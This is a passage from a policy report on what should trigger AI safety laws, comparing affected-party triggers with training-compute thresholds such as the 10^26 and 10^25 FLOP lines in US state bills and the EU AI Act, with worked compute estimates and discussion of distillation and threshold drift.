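# What should switch on an AI safety rule: the people affected or the capabilities of the model?

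## What switches a rule on, and how to tell whether it has lasted

An AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It may require a developer to test a model before release, or an employer to tell job applicants that software scored them. Each rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply to a company, a model or a use. Some triggers concern the people affected, such as whether a consumer, a patient or a child uses the system or is affected by its decisions. Others concern the technology or the company behind it, such as whether a model took an enormous amount of computation to train, did well on a test of dangerous skills, or came from a very large company.

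AI changes faster than legislatures act, so a rule's trigger may no longer pick out the right systems a few years after the rule takes effect. Older laws on privacy, consumer protection and telecommunications had similar problems, and their history offers some evidence about which triggers last.

### The parts of a rule

Suppose a rule says, "A company must test an AI model for harmful behavior before putting it to use, and publish the results, if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train." The trigger is the "if" clause, and most US bills use its figure of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model." The duty is to test and publish. The duty-bearer is the company that puts the model to use. A legislature can change any of these without changing the others. It could keep the trigger and the duty but make the model's original developer the duty-bearer.

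Three imaginary companies can illustrate what happens when only the trigger changes. A laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue sells a very large model with expert knowledge of chemistry only to chemical manufacturers. A twelve-person startup runs a companion chatbot on a small model, and many of its users are 14. A national retailer uses a small model to screen job applicants.

| Kind of trigger | The duty applies if ... | Laboratory | Startup | Retailer |
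|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, by compute | training took more than 10^26 operations | yes | no | no |
| Capability, by test | the model passes a test of chemical-weapons knowledge | probably | no | no |
| Entity | the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | yes | no | yes |
| Channel | the product is a companion chatbot | no | yes | no |
| Affected party | children use the model | no | yes | no |
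| Affected party | the model helps decide who gets a job | no | no | yes |

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. Tests measure this directly, while a compute threshold measures it indirectly, on the assumption that more training makes a more able model. An entity trigger depends on the developer's revenue or spending. A channel trigger depends on the type of product or business, or on how a company releases a system, for example as a download or an online service. An affected-party trigger depends on who is harmed, served or subject to a decision. Two triggers that cover the same company today may not both cover it later. If the startup barred minors and enforced the ban, the child-user rule would no longer apply to it, but the companion-chatbot rule still would.

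Many laws combine triggers. A law is narrower if all its triggers must be met, as when a duty applies only to companies that are both large and above a compute threshold, and broader if any one of them is enough.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

No trigger fits its purpose exactly. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) illustrates this with a stock example from legal theory, a sign that forbids vehicles in a park. If the goal is quiet, the sign is under-inclusive because it allows a noisy crowd, and over-inclusive because it bans a silent vehicle.

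An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between testing harmless models and missing dangerous ones. Suppose that companies offer 100 AI models, and 10 of them could help someone cause a disaster. A compute threshold catches 20 models, 8 of them dangerous, so companies test 12 harmless models for no benefit and miss 2 dangerous ones. A trigger covering every model open to consumers catches 70, of which 9 are dangerous, so companies test 61 harmless models and miss 1 dangerous one. Switching to the consumer trigger therefore means testing 50 more models to find one more dangerous one. At $1 million a test, the extra testing costs $50 million. If it would prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worth the money only if that disaster had more than a 5 percent chance of happening without it.

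Suppose that two years later, better methods let developers build dangerous models with far less computation. Of 100 new models, 10 are again dangerous and the threshold again catches 20, but only 4 of those 20 are dangerous. The threshold now misses 6 dangerous models instead of 2, although the rule has not changed. The consumer trigger might still catch 9, but it too would miss more if developers began keeping their most dangerous models from the public.

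These scores depend on the rule's goal. If the goal were to stop chatbots from deceiving customers, the consumer trigger would fit well and the compute threshold would be nearly useless. Bennett Moses points out that lawmakers often knowingly accept a poor fit in return for a clear rule or a political compromise, but that nobody chooses a poor fit caused by a later invention, which also upsets the balance the drafters struck.

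### The argument over technology-neutral law

Lawyers have long debated whether good drafting can prevent this decay. The usual advice is "technology neutrality", which means writing laws about effects and functions rather than particular machines. This seems to favor affected-party triggers, because "consumer" is neutral on its face and "10^26 operations" is not.

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that the phrase covers several different aims, including that a law should last, that it should treat online and offline conduct alike, and that it should encourage people to take up a new technology. Bennett Moses distinguishes fairness to existing technologies from durability as new ones appear, and argues that drafting can often achieve fairness but cannot guarantee durability.

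Car brakes illustrate the argument. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes favors one device over its rivals. Requiring every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road is fair to all known brakes, but if someone invents a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, the rule bans a safe vehicle. The drafter can make the rule more general by targeting harmful collisions, and can keep generalizing until the law reads "All must act so as to preserve human life". No invention will make that law obsolete, but a car maker couldn't work out from it what to build. Bennett Moses recommends making the law as general as it can be while still having practical effect, leaving the details to an agency that can revise them faster than a legislature can, and relying on courts to read the words in light of their purpose.

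Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating neutrality as a trade-off between a law's sustainability and its legal certainty. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. One of his solutions is to mix abstract and concrete provisions and have the legislature evaluate them periodically.

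Technology can also make legal terms for people ambiguous or too narrow. Before in vitro fertilization, a child's genetic mother and the woman who gave birth were the same person. Afterwards they could be two different people, so a rule awarding custody to "the mother" became ambiguous. Bennett Moses thinks no lawmaker in 1800 could have foreseen this. The Americans with Disabilities Act is closer to a modern affected-party trigger. As it stood in 2007, the Act protected employees whose impairment limited them in the present. Genetic testing let employers learn of diseases that employees might develop later, and the Supreme Court's reading of "limits" seemed to leave those employees unprotected.

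The strongest case against neutrality comes from surveillance law. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 treated messages sent by wire differently from those sent by radio. By the 2000s, agents who wanted to monitor a foreigner abroad had to follow extensive procedures if the call crossed a fiber-optic cable, but almost none if it went by satellite. Kenneth Wainstein, a Justice Department official, urged Congress to define the Act's scope "by reference to who is the subject of the surveillance". In this report's terms, he proposed replacing a technology trigger with an affected-party trigger, and Congress largely adopted the proposal in 2007 and 2008.

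*The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm 2010) argues that such changes are often a mistake. A technology-neutral law avoids covering too little by accepting that it will cover too much, including machines the legislature never examined. Ohm's main example is a 1994 statute that required telephone carriers to build networks that police could wiretap. Congress had studied digital telephone switches, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied the statute to broadband and internet calling, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. In Ohm's view, the law was by then no longer based on the evidence that had justified it.

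A technology-specific law, by contrast, lapses when the technology it names falls out of use, which is when lawmakers should reconsider the issue. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. An older surveillance statute covered devices that recorded "numbers dialed". It applied to landlines, then cordless and mobile phones, without amendment, but it did not fit the internet, and Congress had to revisit the issue in 2001. Drafters can also be too specific. A 2002 law required reports on an FBI internet-monitoring tool by its product name, DCS 1000. Ohm would have used the slightly more general term "packet-capture device".

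The argument only partly transfers to AI. Ohm considers a sunset tolerable in surveillance law because, when the statute lapses, the constitutional limit on unreasonable searches still applies and phone companies remain cautious for fear of lawsuits. Whether a compute threshold can safely expire depends on what protections would remain. Some lawyers think existing law would provide many. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that most inventions need no new law, since killing is murder whatever the device. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further, arguing that the general tools of the common law govern new technology best and that special statutes are brittle and protect incumbents.

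The American railroads are a difficult case for that view. Judges had held that workers assumed the risks of the job, which left companies little reason to buy safety equipment. In 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars, about one in six, had train brakes. In 1893 Congress passed a statute that named safety devices and took away the assumption-of-risk defense from railroads that did not use them. General law had lasted through the arrival of the railroad, but it had protected the companies when it should have protected the workers.

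### Rules and standards

Neutrality and vagueness are separate matters, though they are easy to confuse. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when they get their content. A rule, such as "do not exceed 30 miles per hour", has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge or agency decides whether the conduct met it. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for the official who judges them later.

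Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 for each application, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 for each application. The total cost of *n* applications, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 0.01*n* under the rule and 1 + 0.1*n* under the standard. The two cost the same at 100 applications, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. But if new technology forces a complete redraft of the rule after every 50 applications, the rule costs $10.5 million for each 50 and always costs more than the standard, which costs $6 million for the first 50 and $5 million for each 50 after that.

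On cost alone, this points toward standards for the few companies that build frontier models and toward precise rules for hiring software that thousands of employers use. Kaplow's other consideration points the opposite way, because people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily learn beforehand what it requires. If the feared harm is a catastrophe, a court that decides afterwards what a standard required does so too late to prevent it.

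### Four tests of survival

A law can outlast a change in technology in some respects and fail in others, so it helps to put separate questions to the record:

1. Does the text still apply to anything that people do?
2. Does it still reach the cases that its drafters meant it to reach?
3. How much amendment, or stretching by courts and agencies, did that take?
4. Could companies tell in advance that the law covered them?

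The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows why we need the second question. Congress passed it so that copyright owners would receive payment for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. The Act still applied to tape after copying moved to the internet, and Bennett Moses lists it among statutes that technology has made less relevant.

On the third question, Ronald Leenes, a scholar of technology regulation, recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court applied a property provision to electricity. The court reasoned that the provision protected a person's assets, and that electricity resembles other assets because people can control, transfer and accumulate it. The law did not have to be amended, but the court had to interpret it inventively. Routine updates should be counted separately, because when an agency revises a figure on a schedule set by the statute, the design is working as planned.

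Stretching a rule's wording tends to make its application harder to foresee. The 1994 wiretapping statute exempted "information services", and universities and libraries argued that broadband was one. They lost eleven years after the statute was enacted. General wording can leave firms unsure how to comply even when no court is involved. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that companies can easily follow an order to install a particular component, but may not know which equipment would meet a performance standard, especially if they are small. Some regulators respond by listing examples of technology that would comply.

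A law can pass all four tests without being good. A statute can last because it is so broad that it covers everything, and in Ohm's view it is sometimes better for a law to expire at the right time.

### Why the record is hard to read

Affected-party laws are often broad standards too. The FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices toward consumers, differs from a 10^26 compute threshold both in what triggers it and in how much it leaves to be decided later. If the Act has lasted longer, that may be due more to the breadth of the word "unfair", and to the agency and courts that kept reinterpreting it, than to any reference to consumers. A fair comparison is between rules of similar precision. A duty owed to users under 13 is a precise affected-party rule, so it should be compared with a compute threshold. The FTC Act should be compared with a broad capability standard, such as a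 duty on any model that "poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties." Such pairs are scarce, which limits how much anyone can attribute to the trigger alone.

The well-known cases are not a random sample either. Lawyers write about statutes that failed publicly or that courts rescued in some striking way. They rarely write about laws that covered a new machine without trouble, or laws that everybody stopped using. Writers also choose examples to suit a thesis. Ohm's come from surveillance, where the danger is an unchecked government, and a lapse there harms different people than a lapse in a rule on private AI developers. We therefore cannot work out a survival rate for either kind of trigger by counting famous survivors and failures. We can still learn from individual histories how a particular trigger failed, and whether an AI law has the same weakness.

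## Training-compute thresholds: what is counted and who is caught

The most common capability trigger in recent AI law is the compute threshold. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, whereas the FLOP figures that chip makers advertise are rates per second.

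### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute can serve as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a more capable model could give more help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, bases its case on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text it has not seen before. The error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, while practical skills also improve but sometimes in jumps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations.

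Some researchers think these sudden jumps in skill come from pass-or-fail scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that pass or fail is often what matters, since an almost correct answer to a math problem is still wrong. If dangerous skills can also appear suddenly, a regulator has a reason to look first at the models trained with the most compute.

Compute also has practical advantages. Developers plan their use of chips before training starts, so they can estimate the total then, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous skills until it is trained or count its users until it is released. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the total without learning the developer's secrets. Because chips are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and startups without a separate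 exemption.

### The American and European lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

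By then the figure of 10^26 had spread to the states. Senator Scott Wiener used it in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois SB 315 use it too.

| Rule | Line, in operations | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
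| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Developer reports to the federal government |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost test | Model is a "covered model" |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" |
| EU AI Act, upper line | 10^25 | Law presumes "systemic risk" unless the provider rebuts it |
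| EU AI Act, lower line | 10^23 | Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |

No known model had been trained with 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that tracks AI development, identifies the first as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released sixteen months after the order. The American threshold was a guess about where future danger might begin. The upper European threshold is ten times lower, and GPT-4 had probably exceeded it before the AI Act became law.

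Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 sets other conditions besides training compute. A model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A weather model trained with 10^27 operations could therefore fall outside the law.

Europe's lower threshold works similarly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The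 threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model can count with fewer than 10^23.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

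A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the most capable ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

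What counts as "most advanced" changes as the leading models improve. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train has a weak argument for an exception if the leading models used twice as much compute, and a much better one if they used fifty times as much. SB 53's definition has no such exception, so a general-purpose model at 1.1 × 10^26 is a frontier model however far it has fallen behind the leading ones. The National Law Review reports that the European rules for general-purpose models stayed in place when the EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026.

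### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more operations.

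A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the European upper line and below the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is a real model of about this size, and Epoch AI puts it at 3.8 × 10^25. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

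which is above both.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one. Among the small models that the Commission examined when it set the lower line, one had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the line. Another had only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the line.

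The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of them. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion on each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Putting all the parameters into the formula would overstate its compute twentyfold.

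Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations if they run at half that speed for 90 days. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 26,000 chips.

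The Commission accepts either method, with an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### What goes into the total

The formula covers one training run, but development usually involves more than one. After the first and usually largest run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Some of the training text may come from other models.

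SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Commission's approach is broader at the upper threshold, where providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. At the lower threshold, they count only compute that directly changed the model's parameters.

| Compute spent on | California SB 53 | EU, 10^25 line |
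|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | not named | counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | not named | need not count |
| Training a "teacher" model | not named | need not count |
| Training a separate model to score answers | not named | need not count |
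| Safety tests and failed experiments | not named | need not count |

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that researchers have established scaling laws for pre-training but not for later stages, that developers fine-tune the same model too many times to keep remeasuring its compute, and that fine-tuning adds little. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. An extra 14 percent could still put a model over a threshold of 10^26 operations, since it would raise a pre-training total of 9 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26.

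The third argument has weakened since. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it. A law that counted only pre-training would have treated GPT-5 as the lesser concern. The broader Californian and European counts include training done after pre-training, but a more capable model still won't necessarily have a higher total.

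The treatment of synthetic data and teacher models can change the total a great deal. A teacher is a model whose output a developer uses to train another, usually smaller one, in a process called distillation. Suppose a student model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European upper line. Now suppose that 5 trillion of those tokens came from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Generating text needs only the prediction half of the arithmetic, about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the developer must add

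2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations.

The total is now 1.3 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. If the developer generated ten tokens for every one it kept, the compute spent on the discarded text also counts, and the total is 4.9 × 10^25. If the generated text is publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate it counts and the total is 9 × 10^24, because the Commission reasons that developers may be unable to tell such text from other public data. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher are never counted. A student with the same number of parameters and the same final training text can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how its developer obtained the text.

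The drafters also had to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. The Commission instead treats the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 4 × 10^25, not far from the Californian figure.

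A company that modifies a model may be unable to learn or estimate how much compute the original took. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that threshold is twelve times lower than the one the downstream company would face if the original developer had disclosed its figure. The Commission says few modifications came near a third of the original compute in 2025, but it expects more to do so as developers use more compute for later training.

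### How many models are above each line

The latest detailed public counts date from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models probably trained with more than 10^25 operations and 22 more that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run it knows of, which brings the number of models above 10^26 to at least three.

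Many more models exceed the 10^23 threshold. Epoch AI reported in May 2025 that at least 324 models were likely above it. Two months later The Stack, a technology news site, gave Epoch AI's tally as 201 identified models and another 126 possible ones, for a total of 327.

All these numbers are probably far too low for late 2026. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slower scenario and 80 in a faster one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. No later count of comparable detail is available to check these forecasts.

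Even the 2025 counts are largely inferred, because many developers do not disclose their compute. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It estimated compute for several other models from their test scores, based on the scores of models with known compute. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25, and an error of that size would put the true number at 0.7 × 10^25 or 3.5 × 10^25.

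Other estimates are based on what developers say about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. That range covers almost the entire gap between the European and American thresholds.

Epoch AI's projections count each large training run once. They treat V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a single model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more models.

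This uncertainty mostly affects outsiders. A developer knows what chips it used and for how long, and providers above the upper European threshold must report their compute to the Commission to two significant figures. Compute thresholds therefore do well on one test of a lasting trigger, which is whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them. Journalists, researchers and rival companies find it much harder to check whether a developer has wrongly excluded itself.

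### Whether compute predicts danger

Sara Hooker's essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the best-known case against these laws. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, which develops and sells language models, so she and her employer had a commercial stake in which models regulators covered. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), based partly on the essay, splits the objection into two claims, that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk.

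To support the first claim, Cohere points to better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and new model designs, all of which can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. It also lists small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) beat Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM (176 billion).

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameters and the laws' thresholds are based on compute. Llama-3 8B has about one twenty-second of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, against about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula, training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, so the objection still holds, but less strongly. Both models were also well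 below the 10^25 threshold, and the comparison does not show whether a model as small as Llama could match the leading models above it.

The second claim is harder to answer. How dangerous a model is depends partly on its training data, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, and a count of operations measures none of these. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight in medicine, where the measurement has a clear, well-documented link to harm. It warns that developers may work to stay under a number instead of making their models safer. It also says that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds. That was probably right for the American threshold in July 2024 but not for the European one, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

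Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They respond to Hooker that a threshold should only be a first filter. It should determine which models developers must report and test, and the test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator may require precautions from the start, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary. The Institute for Law & AI article likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

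Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that testing every new model for dangerous skills would avoid the need for a proxy, but that large companies could afford the tests far more easily than startups. If each test cost $1 million, testing the 324 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^23 in 2025 would have cost $324 million. Testing only the 33 above 10^25 would have cost $33 million, and testing only the two above 10^26 would have cost $2 million. Cohere suggests complementary measures or thresholds that change over time, but any measure that requires testing first brings back part of this cost.

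The filter argument deals well with over-inclusion. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and may have to do nothing more. The argument is much weaker on under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to cover such models. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, and the European Commission can designate individual small models, although it must first find out that they are dangerous. *California SB 53* (2025) leaves the problem to future lawmakers. In an attached finding, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

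## Keeping a numerical threshold current

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two opposite ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are well behind the most capable ones. This is a reason to raise it. Developers also find better methods, so a model below the threshold can come to do what only a model above it could do before, which is a reason to lower it.

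### Training runs grow past the line

Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from 10 by 2026 to 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A model counts as notable if, for example, it sets a performance record, costs a great deal to train or attracts many users. The projection assumes the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off after the next few years, and rises to 528 if companies build a $1 trillion computing cluster by then and more of them train very large models. The total number of models above 10^26 operations would probably be higher, because a model far behind the leaders is less likely to count as notable.

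Few of the 235 would be near the frontier. In the middle projection, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and 10^26 operations is about average for a notable model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. If the largest in 2025 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest in 2030 would use about 5 × 10^29. A model just above the American threshold would then still legally be a frontier model, with about one five-thousandth of the largest model's compute.

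Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Epoch AI expects the first models above 10^27 FLOP about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 models above 10^27 by 2030. A regulator with a fixed staff would have to keep raising the threshold or give each model less attention.

### The same ability takes less compute

Suppose training a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon initially takes 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for any given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After *t* years, the same ability takes 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the European threshold of 10^25. After three years, it is about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

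The threefold rate is only an assumption. Epoch AI reports that estimates of the real rate range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and three is near the middle of that range in proportional terms. The range is wide enough to matter for the law. The compute needed for the ability would fall tenfold, from the American line to the European one, in almost four years at the slow rate and in less than 17 months at the fast one.

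| Years from now | Line that keeps pace with the largest run | Compute for the same ability, falling 1.8-fold a year | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

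At the threefold rate, a threshold that kept pace with the largest training runs would, after three years, be about 2,600 times higher than one that still covered models with the same ability. No single number can do both, so lawmakers have to choose which they want the threshold to do.

A model can remain dangerous after more advanced models overtake it. At the threefold rate, 10^26 operations two years from now would achieve what 9 × 10^26 would achieve today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. If a law aims to prevent a fixed amount of harm, such as the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the American frontier laws, that model is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it. The European definition is relative to the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold. The case for a relative definition is that people may have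 had time to prepare for what older models can do, for instance by using newer models to find and fix weaknesses in software. That seems more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where defenses such as vaccines take longer to build.

### Distillation and the compute spent on answers

Those rates describe training a model from scratch. A developer that already has a capable model can produce a cheap one much faster. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists several ways to do this besides distillation. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits, pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. Each method keeps much of the original model's behavior at a fraction of the cost.

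Not all of these methods get around the law. The American definitions count the original training run as well as later modifications, so a quantized or pruned copy of a model above the line probably remains above it. Distillation is a more serious gap because the student is a new model with a training run of its own. Take the earlier example of a model with 1 trillion parameters and a training total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose it writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Training the student takes

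6 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations,

which is 33 times below the American line. Writing the text took the teacher another 10^25 operations. Even if the law counted those, the total would be only 1.3 × 10^25.

How much of a dangerous skill a distilled model learns depends on the training text its teacher model generates, so a regulator can infer little about the distilled model's danger from a small compute total. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's wording.

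Thresholds based on training compute also leave out inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16. If a user has it try a thousand times and keeps the best result, the total is about 10^19. That is tiny next to the compute used in training, but on a hard problem the extra compute can turn a likely failure into a likely success. The user may also decide to use it long after the developer has worked out whether the law applies.

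Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster at about the time that developers started using more reinforcement learning and models started spending more compute on each answer and writing out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a set of coding problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Because these related changes came together, the gain from inference compute alone is hard to measure. This matters legally because California and the EU count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but not the compute it later spends on users' questions.

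### What developers disclosed in 2026

The estimates of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year predate 2026, when at least one leading developer improved its training unusually fast. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. This is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share and use in common safety standards.

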